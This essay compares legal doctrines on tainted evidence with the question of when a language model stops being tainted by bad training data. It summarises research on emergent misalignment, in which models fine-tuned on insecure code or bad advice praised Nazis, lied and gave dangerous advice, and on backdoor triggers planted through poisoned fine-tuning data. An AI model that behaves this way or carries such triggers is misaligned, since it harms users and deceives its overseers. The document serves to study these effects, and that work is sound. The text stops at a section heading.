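# When does a trained model stop being tainted by problematic training data?

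## What does it mean to say that a trained model is tainted?

A language model is a program that produces text, and nearly everything it can do comes from the text its developer trained it on. Sometimes that text turns out to include bad material, such as pirated books, private medical records, or advice that would injure anyone who followed it. People then call the model tainted. Lawyers use the same word for evidence that police found through an illegal search. In both cases, the bad act is over by the time anyone notices the problem, and the dispute is about something that resulted from it.

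### How a language model is made

Developers build a model in stages, and how much they can do about bad data later depends on the stage at which it came in. Few companies publish the details of these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly all of them for its open model family Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

The first stage is pretraining. The model starts as a large set of numbers called weights (32 billion in the larger Olmo 3). A training program feeds it text, has it predict each next token (a word or word fragment), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and code, then went through two shorter stages on more selective text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant.

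Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer trains the base model on example prompts with answers, about 2.27 million of them for the smaller of the Olmo 3 reasoning models. After that, the Olmo team used preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. They can later return to a checkpoint and train it differently from there.

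Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. A model whose outputs serve as training data is called a teacher, and the model that trains on them is its student. A student can learn more from those outputs than its developer intended. The Olmo team filtered out answers that mentioned other developers and answers with too many Chinese political values in their reasoning. A model's lineage consists of its data, its starting weights and the earlier models behind them, so it can include material that the model's developer never saw.

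### Why nobody can simply take the data out again

Each training example shifts many weights by small amounts, and each later example adjusts the weights that earlier ones have already changed, so the finished weights don't store each example's contribution separately. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress the contrast with a database, where one can find a record and delete it. A model's weights contain no comparable record, but a developer can remove the example from the training set and train a new model.

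Some simple kinds of machine learning allow exact deletion. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples whole and labels a new item by looking at the closest ones. Deleting an example leaves exactly the classifier that never had it. For neural networks, which include language models, they know of no exact method that avoids retraining. Developers usually shorten the retraining by going back to a checkpoint from before the bad data and continuing without it. The time saved depends on how late in training the bad data appeared. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days, and the later stages took about 9. Fixing a fault in the fine-tuning data would mean repeating days of training, while fixing one in the first week of pretraining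 would mean repeating almost the whole run.

Some machine unlearning methods avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights to try to approximate the retrained model. Brimhall and colleagues tested four of them on small image classifiers and could distinguish the results from models retrained without the data. Bogen and colleagues say removing data's influence is even harder for language models, because most methods either require preparation before training or need too much computation at that scale.

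### Wrongly obtained, or harmful to learn from

Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *AI model disgorgement*, list four kinds of data that a developer may come to regret using: personal, proprietary, toxic and low-quality. The complaint about personal or proprietary data is usually about a past act, that someone took or used the material without the right to do so. With toxic or low-quality data, people object to something bad the model does now because of what it learned.

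The first complaint can still hold however much the model improves. In *Position*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) suppose that engineers could alter a trained model until its outputs had exactly the same probabilities as those of a model retrained without the infringing works. They argue that the developer would still be liable because the infringement was complete at the moment of copying, much as a thief who returns the goods has still committed a theft.

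This is a position paper, and its premise that unauthorised training on copyrighted work is infringement is open to dispute. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make a narrower distinction, based on the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. They read the case as saying that training on lawfully obtained books can be fair use, a defence in US copyright law, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies is not, even if the books are bought later. On either view the wrong is a past act, and no test of how the model behaves today can show whether it happened.

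A clean history doesn't settle the second complaint either, because a model trained on lawful data can still do the unwanted thing. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which the character appears. It can still draw him when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". Conversely, a model trained on stolen books may never reproduce a line of them. Images of child sexual abuse, which Brimhall and colleagues note were present in datasets behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raise both complaints because they are illegal to possess and dangerous for a model to learn from. But evidence that answers one complaint generally doesn't answer the other.

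### A whole model, or one behaviour

There is also a choice about what carries the taint. Mukherjee and Chang attach it to entire models. Under their proposed rule, if a court found that one model was trained unlawfully, courts would presume that any later model "principally derived" from its outputs or weights was also tainted. The later developer could rebut this by proving an independent lineage or a curative rebuild. Nobody would have to identify a particular bad output. Treating the entire model as tainted suits a complaint about how it was made, because that history belongs to the whole model.

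Calling a whole model tainted is too coarse when the complaint is about its behaviour. Experimenters can measure a behaviour as the rate at which the model gives a certain kind of answer to a certain set of prompts. A model has many such rates, and bad data may change a few of them without affecting the rest.

An experiment by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, shows how much they can differ. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were ordinary and contained no fish. The resulting model gave no malicious answers to their standard open-ended questions, and it did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But it gave misaligned replies 8.7% of the time to the message "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip". The model as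 a whole is trivially tainted because the poisoned recipes are in its lineage, but their effect shows up in its conversation about fishing and not in its TruthfulQA answers.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the clearest case of data that is harmful to learn from. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

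Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese press summary of Betley and colleagues' follow-up paper in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The team named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful examples.

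Later work has reproduced emergent misalignment with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on any of the wrong-answer sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not, so extra training alone was not the cause. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and under reinforcement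 learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on three of these sets. Every model they tested became misaligned, and one OLMo model trained on bad career advice had a misalignment rate of about 45%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that even within one model, the damage varies from one test question to the next. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity on those questions before the harmful fine-tuning.

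That last finding hints at why it is hard to say which data is to blame. Betley's training examples were coding answers, not praise of Nazis, so a search of the data for the bad behaviour would have found nothing, although the data caused it. The fine-tuning data may also be only part of the cause. Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for directions in its internal activity that grew stronger after bad fine-tuning. The one with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned without any bad fine-tuning, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns a range of characters in pretraining, some of them nasty, and that narrow bad examples amplify one of these. If they are right, the harmful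 behaviour comes partly from the clean pretraining data as well as from the bad fine-tuning data.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes a model on 120,000 example prompts and answers. An employee later discovers that 6,000 of the answers, or 5%, give bad advice. On the company's test questions, the model gives harmful advice in 20% of its answers. T denotes the tainted set, here the 6,000 examples with bad advice, and C denotes the clean set, which is all the other training data, here the remaining 114,000 fine-tuning examples and all of the pretraining text.

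A model fine-tuned on data that includes some bad samples seems clearly tainted, and some published results support that view. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that 1–5% misaligned samples in an otherwise clean fine-tuning set were enough to induce substantial dishonesty. Such contamination could also happen in practice. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data because such samples can enter production by accident.

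Other results should make the developer hesitate. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. At 5%, the model's misalignment score was still zero, although the toxic persona had already become more active. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and only at 75% for code. A rate of 20% from a 5% share is higher than that experiment would suggest, though the comparison is loose because 5% of 6,000 is just 300 bad examples and the score counted malicious or illegal suggestions, not bad advice in general.

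The harm could also come from something other than the bad data. C. Wang and colleagues had an internal version of GPT-4o that was trained to comply with every request. It scored 7% on their misalignment test before they added any bad advice to its training. Among other things, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning it on benign text by human writers made this particular fault worse.

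Let r(D) be the rate of harmful advice on the test questions for a model trained on dataset D. The developer knows that r(C + T), the rate for the model it actually trained, is 20%, but it doesn't know r(C), the rate for a model trained in the same way on the clean set alone. If r(C) is zero, the harmful advice depends entirely on T. If r(C) is 19%, the harmful advice hardly depends on T, and retraining without the 6,000 examples would lower the rate by only one percentage point.

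Suppose next that the developer trains the model further on good advice and the measured rate falls to zero. The link to T may be gone, or it may persist on prompts unlike the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat data. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answer like code.

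The developer may also want to show that a useful ability is untainted, such as explaining medical terms, which the model could have learned from the same 6,000 answers. An American court deciding whether to admit evidence linked to an illegal search would consider three arguments: that the link has become too weak to matter, that the same evidence also came from a separate and lawful source, or that it would have been found anyway. The developer has a test score, a list of bad examples and old checkpoints. What evidence would justify saying that a behaviour no longer depends on those 6,000 answers?

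## How do courts decide that evidence is no longer tainted?

American judges have faced a question much like the developer's for about a century. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and an arrest counts as a seizure. In 1914 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use evidence from an unlawful search against the victim of that search. Lawyers call this the exclusionary rule. The rule can exclude reliable evidence, since a bag of heroin proves the same thing whether or not the police had a warrant, so judges have had to work out its limits.

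### Evidence that leads to other evidence

The rule would be easy to evade if it covered only what the police found during the search itself. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), the government learned from an unlawful search what certain documents contained, then tried to use that knowledge to subpoena the same documents from their owners. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, refused to allow it. But he added that facts obtained illegally do not "become sacred and inaccessible", and that the government may prove them like any others if it also learns them from an independent source. The Court still quoted this passage four decades later. On this view, the taint attaches to the way the government learned a fact rather than to the fact itself.

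The U.S. Supreme Court introduced the terms courts use in *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a tax fraud case involving illegal wiretaps. The Court had already overturned the convictions once because of the wiretaps. At the retrial, the judge refused to let the defendants ask the prosecution how else it had used the information. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, held that they were entitled to ask, and to try to prove that a substantial part of the case was "a fruit of the poisonous tree". He added that a clever argument might trace a causal connection between a wiretap and the government's proof long after the connection had stopped mattering. At some point, he wrote, the link may "have become so attenuated as to dissipate the taint". He gave no formula for finding that point and left it to the good sense of trial judges.

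### One chain of arrests, several results

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) is still the leading case on evidence that police obtain as a result of an earlier illegal act. In 1959, federal narcotics agents in San Francisco arrested Hom Way, who had heroin on him. He told them he had bought heroin from "Blackie Toy", who ran a laundry on Leavenworth Street. Six or seven agents then went to a laundry on that street run by James Wah Toy, though they had no evidence that he was Blackie Toy. When one of them showed a badge, Toy slammed the door and ran. The agents broke in, followed him to the bedroom where his wife and child were sleeping, and handcuffed him.

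Toy said he sold no drugs but knew a man called Johnny who did, and he described Johnny's house. The agents found Johnny Yee there, and he handed over just under an ounce of heroin. Yee said that Toy and a man known as "Sea Dog" had brought it to him. Toy identified Sea Dog as Wong Sun, and the agents arrested Wong Sun at his home. After a formal hearing, he was released on his promise to return. Several days later he came back voluntarily, and he confessed after an agent told him that he could stay silent and have a lawyer.

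The agents had no adequate grounds for arresting Toy, and the U.S. Supreme Court excluded what he said in the bedroom. The government argued that he had spoken of his own free will, but the Court thought it unreasonable to infer this about a man whom armed agents had just chased and handcuffed. It also excluded the heroin as evidence against Toy. The prosecutor had admitted at trial that "we wouldn't have found those drugs except that Mr. Toy helped us to".

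The Court held that Wong Sun's confession was admissible. It assumed that his arrest had been illegal too, but he had since gone home and chosen to come back. The Court did not think it decisive that he probably would not have confessed if he had never been arrested. It said that evidence is not fruit of the poisonous tree merely because the police would not have found it without breaking the law. A judge should ask whether the police obtained it "by exploitation of that illegality" or by means distinct enough to be free of the taint.

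The heroin had a further twist. The prosecution could not use it against Toy, but it could use it against Wong Sun, because taking it from Yee had not invaded Wong Sun's privacy. The same drugs were tainted for one defendant and clean for the other. (Wong Sun got a new trial anyway, since the trial judge might have relied on Toy's inadmissible statement to corroborate his confession.)

### Attenuation

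Toy spoke within minutes of the break-in and Wong Sun spoke days later, but most disputed confessions come somewhere in between. The U.S. Supreme Court considered one in *Brown v. Illinois* (1975). Two Chicago detectives investigating a murder broke into Richard Brown's apartment, searched it, and arrested him at gunpoint when he came home. They had no warrant or adequate grounds. At the police station they read him the *Miranda* warnings, which tell suspects that they may stay silent and have a lawyer. Less than two hours after the arrest, Brown made a statement that placed him at the killing. He made another around 3 a.m., after further warnings.

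The Illinois Supreme Court had ruled that the warnings broke the causal connection between the arrest and the statements. The US Supreme Court rejected this because, if warnings always removed the taint, detectives could arrest people illegally for questioning and still use their statements by first reading them the warnings. It also refused to exclude every statement that would not have been made but for an illegal arrest. It told judges to weigh how much time had passed between the arrest and the confession, whether anything significant had happened in between, and, "particularly, the purpose and flagrancy of the official misconduct".

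All of these factors counted against the prosecution in Brown's case. Less than two hours passed between his arrest and his first statement, and nothing significant happened in between. The detectives testified repeatedly that they had arrested him for questioning, so the illegality was deliberate. The Court treated his later statement as a fruit of the first because Brown, believing he had already confessed, had little reason to keep quiet.

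Time is probably the least useful of the three factors. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree*, a chapter of a Californian manual for prosecutors, notes that courts have called it ambiguous and the least decisive. A long gap can give a suspect time to reflect, but a suspect who spends that time in illegal custody may only feel more pressure. Intervening events are usually more informative, and the outcome of the most disputed recent case depended on one.

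In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), the intervening event was the discovery of an arrest warrant. Courts had disagreed about how much weight such a discovery should carry. A federal appeals court had treated it as decisive when police misconduct was not flagrant, while the Kansas Supreme Court had given it little weight. In *Strieff*, Detective Douglas Fackrell was watching a house in South Salt Lake City after an anonymous tip about drugs. He stopped Edward Strieff, who had just left the house, without the reasonable suspicion the law requires. He ran a check on Strieff's identity card and learned of an outstanding warrant for a traffic violation. He arrested Strieff on the warrant, searched him and found methamphetamine.

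The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that the drugs were admissible. Only minutes separated the illegal stop from the search, which favoured exclusion. But the warrant predated the stop and was unrelated to it, and once Fackrell knew of it he was obliged to arrest Strieff. The majority also judged Fackrell negligent at most, for failing to note when Strieff entered the house and for demanding that Strieff talk to him instead of asking.

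An officer's obligation to arrest seems to matter a good deal. According to the Alameda County District Attorney, if an officer in California stops someone illegally and then learns that the person is on parole, and therefore open to search, that discovery doesn't automatically remove the taint. The officer doesn't have to search a parolee, so the decision to search is easier to trace back to the illegal stop.

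Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Strieff* argued that the warrant was not an intervening event. The detective stopped Strieff to investigate, and checking for warrants was part of the investigation. Finding one was also unsurprising. Utah's database listed more than 180,000 warrants for minor offences, and in Ferguson, Missouri, a town of 21,000 people, 16,000 had outstanding warrants. Police in Newark, New Jersey, stopped 52,235 pedestrians over four years and ran warrant checks on 39,308 of them. The Justice Department found that about 93% of these stops lacked a properly stated justification. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting separately, applied the same three factors as the majority and also found the discovery of the warrant foreseeable.

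The dissenters have the stronger argument on this point if an intervening event is supposed to come from outside the misconduct, and I think most readers of the figures would agree.

If officers can expect routine checks to turn up warrants fairly often, then finding a warrant is one of the things they can gain from an illegal stop.

### Independent source

Attenuation concerns evidence that reached the court through the illegal act. When the police also obtain the same evidence lawfully, courts ask whether they did so independently of the illegal act. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988). On April 6, 1983, federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive two vehicles into a warehouse in South Boston and out again. Other officers later stopped both vehicles and found marijuana in them. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse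 without a warrant, saw bales wrapped in burlap, and left without touching them. They applied for a warrant without mentioning the break-in or the bales. A magistrate issued the warrant about eight hours after the break-in, and the agents went back and seized 270 bales of marijuana.

Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the four-to-three majority in *Murray* separated two meanings of "independent source". If the police learn facts *x* and *y* through an illegal entry and fact *z* in some other way, *z* has an independent source in the looser sense and was never tainted. In the stricter sense, which Holmes had in mind in *Silverthorne*, *x* and *y* have an independent source if the police lawfully learn them a second time. The agents in *Murray* learned about the bales twice, and the Court held that the second discovery could be clean even though the first was tainted.

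This holds only if the warrant was independent of the break-in. The Court described two ways it might not have been. The agents might have told the magistrate something they had learned inside that affected the decision to issue the warrant, or what they saw inside might have prompted them to apply for it.

The agents' motive matters even though the magistrate saw only lawful information, because an illegal search can prompt the warrant application itself. Suppose the agents had enough evidence for a warrant but weren't sure it was worth the paperwork. They break in, see the bales, and then apply, using only what they knew before. Without the break-in, they would not have applied, and there would have been no lawful search. The trial court had never explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant anyway, so the Supreme Court sent the case back to settle that question.

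Murray and Carter argued that the ruling would encourage the police to look first and get a warrant only if they found something. Scalia replied that an officer with enough evidence for a warrant would be foolish to try this, because the officer would later have to convince a trial judge that the illegal entry had not influenced the application or the magistrate. That reply depends on the trial judge's ability to find out what the officers were thinking. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, wanted firmer proof, such as a warrant application made before the police entered. The majority declined to require it, though it said that officers' assurances would not be enough where the facts made them implausible. *Fourth Amendment* (1988), a law journal note on the case, considered the decision an acceptable erosion of the exclusionary rule.

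In practice, judges look for signs that the officers intended to seek a warrant regardless of the illegal search. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Inevitable Discovery Independent Source*, another chapter of the Californian manual, tells prosecutors that the best evidence is that an officer was already writing the warrant application, or going to the station to write it, when the illegal search took place. It also helps if the lawful evidence was so strong that any reasonable officer would have applied for a warrant, or if the crime was serious enough that officers would have taken care to follow proper procedure.

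### Inevitable discovery

Four years before *Murray*, the Court decided a case in which the police never completed the lawful route to the evidence. Ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, in 1968. During a long car journey, a detective drew incriminating statements from the suspect, Robert Williams, in violation of his right to a lawyer, and Williams led the police to Pamela's body. The Supreme Court overturned his first conviction. At his second trial, prosecutors left out the statements but used the body as evidence, according to the textbook chapter *Exclusionary Rule*.

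In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the argument that a search party would have found the body anyway, and established the inevitable discovery exception. Iowa's lawyer told the Court at oral argument that 200 volunteers had been searching the area, looking in ditches along Interstate 80. They were a short distance from the body when the police called off the search because Williams was leading officers to it.

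*The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, a 1997 FBI bulletin, explains that the independent source exception requires the police to actually obtain the evidence lawfully, while inevitable discovery requires only that they would have done so. In *Murray*, Scalia treated inevitable discovery, the newer exception, as an extension of the older one. He wrote that it would make no sense to admit the body because an abandoned search would have found it, but to exclude it if the search had continued and succeeded.

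According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, Williams wanted the state to meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence". The U.S. Supreme Court required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that lawful discovery was more likely than not. It also refused to make the prosecution prove that the police had not acted in bad faith. If the police would have found the body anyway, excluding it would leave them worse off than if they had obeyed the law, whatever the detective had intended. Bad motives therefore don't matter under inevitable discovery, though they can count heavily against the police under attenuation.

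The worry is that it's too easy to say afterwards what would have happened. The Court tried to address this in a footnote, which confined the inquiry to "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". The Iowa search fits that description well, because real volunteers were moving in a known direction and there was a record of the area they had covered and the area they still had to cover.

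A court can admit one observation from an unlawful discovery and exclude another, as in a 1978 California case that the Alameda County District Attorney cites. Witnesses to a fatal hit-and-run had noted the car's licence number, but the police found the car by unlawful means. They would soon have traced it lawfully and seen the same damage, so testimony about the damage was admissible. The court excluded testimony about raindrops on the car, which suggested that someone had just driven it, because the police would not have traced the car lawfully in time to see them.

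Other decisions rest on a longer chain of hypothetical events. In 2010 a federal appeals court admitted drugs from a car after police had arrested the driver without adequate grounds. It reasoned that the officers could lawfully have detained him for ten minutes, that they would have had a dog sniff the outside of the car in that time, and that the dog would have detected the drugs. A chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If discovery depends on two independent steps that each have a 70% chance of happening, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, just short of a preponderance. Another federal appeals court has therefore required "a high level of confidence" that every necessary contingency would have been resolved in the government's favor.

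Bloom (1992), in *Inevitable Discovery*, concluded that lower courts had stretched the inevitable discovery exception beyond what the Supreme Court intended, weakening both the exclusionary rule and the warrant requirement. Courts disagree about whether a lawful investigation must have been in progress when the police broke the law. Farb, in *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule under the United States Constitution*, describes a state court that refused to require this and preferred to decide case by case. Courts have been stricter about searches without a warrant. They are generally unwilling to accept that officers who could have obtained a warrant, but didn't try, would inevitably have obtained one. Accepting that argument would mean that officers with good grounds for a search never needed a warrant.

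### Why but-for dependence is not enough

A result has but-for dependence on a cause if it would not have occurred without that cause. The prosecution denies such dependence when it argues independent source (the police did get the evidence lawfully) or inevitable discovery (they would have gotten it lawfully). Attenuation is different because it can apply even when everyone agrees that the police would not have obtained the evidence without the illegal act.

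The Supreme Court stated the relationship most directly in *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), where it held that but-for dependence on a violation is necessary for excluding evidence but not sufficient. Police with a valid warrant to search Booker Hudson's house announced themselves but waited only a few seconds before entering, which broke the rule that they must give the occupants a reasonable time to answer. They found drugs and a gun. The Court found no but-for dependence, because officers who had waited longer would still have carried out the search and found the same things. The majority would have admitted the evidence even if it had depended on the violation. As the Alameda County District Attorney quotes the opinion, exclusion may not rest on "the mere fact that a constitutional violation was a 'but-for' cause".

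The majority in *Hudson* also gave attenuation a second meaning, which applies when excluding the evidence would not serve the interests protected by the rule the police broke, however direct the link between the violation and the evidence. The rule about waiting at the door protects people from violence, property damage and the indignity of a sudden intrusion. It has never protected an interest in keeping evidence from officers with a warrant, so excluding the drugs would not have served its purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this reasoning when it defined attenuation in *Strieff*.

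All of this follows from the purpose of the exclusionary rule, which is to deter the police from breaking the law by removing what they might gain from it. Excluding evidence doesn't undo an illegal search, and the Court has said that the rule exists "to prevent, not to repair". In *Wong Sun* the justices also gave a second reason, that federal courts should not take part in using unconstitutionally obtained evidence, but courts have since relied mainly on deterrence.

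Deterrence explains features of the tests that causation can't. An officer's purpose doesn't affect how strongly an arrest caused a confession, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to discourage deliberate illegality. Justice Lewis Powell made this explicit in a separate opinion in *Brown*, where he argued that the taint ends when the deterrent benefit of excluding the evidence no longer justifies the loss of that evidence. He would have required a clear break in the chain of events after a flagrant violation, such as a meeting with a lawyer or an appearance before a magistrate. He would usually have accepted proper warnings and a voluntary statement after a technical violation, such as an arrest made in good faith on a warrant that a court later found invalid. Courts could then treat two confessions with identical causal histories differently because of what the officers knew.

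The same purpose limits how far exclusion goes. In *Nix* the Court said that the police should end up in the same position as if they had obeyed the law, not a worse one. Taking away only the advantage they gained is supposed to be enough to deter them. Whether it is enough depends on how often officers get caught and how reliably judges can work out what would have happened if the police had obeyed the law.

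### Who has to prove it

Under *Nardone*, a defendant must first prove that the police acted illegally, and may then try to show that a substantial part of the case came from that illegality. The government may respond that its evidence had an independent origin. Later cases require the prosecution to show that the taint is gone. In *Brown*, the U.S. Supreme Court required the state to show that a confession made after an illegal arrest was admissible, and ruled against Illinois because it had not done so. In *Murray* and *Nix*, the prosecution likewise had to show that it had obtained the evidence lawfully or would have done so. Because the prosecution bears this burden, courts exclude the evidence if the record is evenly balanced.

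*Kastigar v. United States* (1972) imposed a stricter burden in a neighbouring area of law. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the government can compel a witness to testify by granting immunity. This is a promise not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, to prosecute that witness. The Supreme Court held that the promise could adequately replace the right to stay silent only if the prosecution bore a heavy burden afterwards. A defendant only has to show that he testified under immunity. The prosecution must then prove that all the evidence it plans to use came from a legitimate source wholly independent of the testimony, and it can't meet that burden just by rebutting the links that the defendant identifies.

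The difference matters most when the influence is hard to trace. A defendant who must point to a specific tainted item will lose if the testimony merely helped prosecutors to decide which witnesses to call or which questions to ask. Under *Kastigar*, uncertainty of that kind is the prosecution's problem. The three tests for illegal searches are less demanding, and they differ in the kind of proof they call for:

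| Test | What the judge must decide | Actual or hypothetical route | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation (*Wong Sun*, *Brown*, *Strieff*) | Whether the link between the illegal act and the evidence is too weak to justify exclusion | Actual, and it runs through the illegal act; no separate lawful route is necessary | Time elapsed; intervening events, such as release from custody or a valid arrest warrant; the purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct |
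| Independent source (*Silverthorne*, *Murray*) | Whether the police in fact obtained the same evidence by a lawful route that owed nothing to the illegal act | Actual, though the judge must also decide whether the police would have taken that route anyway | A warrant application free of illegally obtained information; signs of an earlier decision to apply, such as a draft begun before the illegal search |
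| Inevitable discovery (*Nix*) | Whether the police would more likely than not have obtained the evidence lawfully | Hypothetical | A search already in progress; routine procedures that would have uncovered the evidence; historical facts that the defence can check |

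## What do the three legal tests ask of a trained model?

Each legal test can be restated as a claim about training runs that somebody could carry out. A developer can retrain the model without the bad data and look at the result, though this may cost more than anyone will pay. The judges in *Nix* could not repeat the search to see whether the volunteers would have reached the body.

### The effect of the tainted set

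Let A be the training procedure, which covers everything the developer does to turn data into a finished model. A takes in a dataset and a random seed, s, which settles the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Let φ (the Greek letter phi) be the rate of one behaviour on a fixed set of prompts, for instance the share of the company's test questions that draw harmful advice. C and T are still the clean and tainted sets. The effect of T is then:

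effect of T = mean over s of φ(A(C + T, s)) − mean over s of φ(A(C, s))

The developer trains many models with the tainted set and many without it, averages the rate in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. In the invented example, these averages are r(C + T) and r(C).

Averaging is needed because two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently. Suppose five runs with the 6,000 bad answers give rates of 17, 19, 20, 21 and 23%, and five runs without them give 16, 18, 19, 20 and 22%. The averages are 20% and 19%, so the effect is one percentage point. A developer who trained only one model each way could have found anything from a seven-point rise to a five-point fall.

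The average describes a training recipe, though, and the complaint is usually about one particular model in use. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to all methods that rely on retraining, because they give the same answer for every model a procedure might produce. If the deployed model is the 23% one, the average doesn't establish what the bad answers did to it.

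Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define influence in nearly the same way in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, and one of their experiments found a large effect. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on science questions, including some examples planted to make it give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. When they removed the tenth of the examples that one attribution method ranked as most responsible, the rate fell to about 5%, so the effect of that tenth was roughly 76 percentage points.

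Their main argument is that a question about influence has no answer until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the data and the training that follows. On a small image classifier, where they could compute the answers exactly, they ranked training examples by the effect of removing each one and again by the effect of giving it more weight, and the two rankings differed. The choice of φ, the behaviour being measured, matters just as much. When some of the science questions had wrong answers and others had mismatched explanations, measuring the model's answer worked best for finding the wrong answers, while measuring its explanation was generally better for finding the mismatched explanations.

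Even "without T" is ambiguous. The developer could delete the 6,000 bad answers or replace them with good answers to the same questions. Lawyers face the same ambiguity with any but-for question. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of a driver who was ten miles an hour over the limit. It is unclear how fast he would otherwise have been going, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. They say the practical solution in law is to change only the condition at issue. The formula above does this by deleting T and keeping A and C as they were. Replacing the bad answers would measure something else, since the good answers may themselves reduce harmful advice.

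### The tests as claims about training runs

Inevitable discovery becomes the claim that the effect of T is near zero, meaning that the clean data would have produced the behaviour at about the same rate without T. The developer has to decide beforehand what counts as near zero, say two percentage points. Showing statistically that the effect is within that limit is a separate problem.

For a trained model, the independent source test requires a model that shows the behaviour and has no T anywhere in its lineage. That model may have a different developer, training data and training procedure. The lineage condition is the demanding one, because a model that never saw the 6,000 answers would still fail if it had learned from a teacher model that did.

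One such model is enough, but it doesn't show how T affected the original. Another company's clean model might explain medical terms very well even though this developer's model learned to do so entirely from the 6,000 answers. Also, both entries in *Murray* led to the same bales, whereas a clean model offers the same kind of ability in different weights. Its existence is a good reason to let the developer use the clean model, but a weaker reason to let it keep the tainted one.

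A single experiment can support claims of both inevitable discovery and independent source. If the developer retrains on C alone to test inevitable discovery, and the new model shows the behaviour, that model is also an independent source because it has no T in its lineage. But an independent source doesn't always support a claim of inevitable discovery, as the other company's model shows.

Attenuation involves a later stage of training, on data U. The claim is that T had an effect, that the effect shrank to near zero after training on U, and that it stays near zero when someone probes the model. To test this, a developer compares models trained on C and T and then U with models trained on C alone and then U. Suppose the rates are 20% and 1% before training on U, and 2% and 1% afterwards. The effect has fallen from 19 percentage points to one. If the developer then asks the same questions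 in a different format and gets 15% and 1%, an effect of 14 points remains that didn't show up in the standard format. Format made the same kind of difference for the GPT-4o model trained partly on insecure code.

So the claim has to hold for many versions of φ, one for each way of probing, and no list of probes is complete. U must also be free of T. A developer who uses the tainted model to write the later training data may put back what they were trying to remove.

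None of these claims has a place for the developer's purpose or fault, which counted so heavily against the police in *Brown*.

### When two sources are each enough

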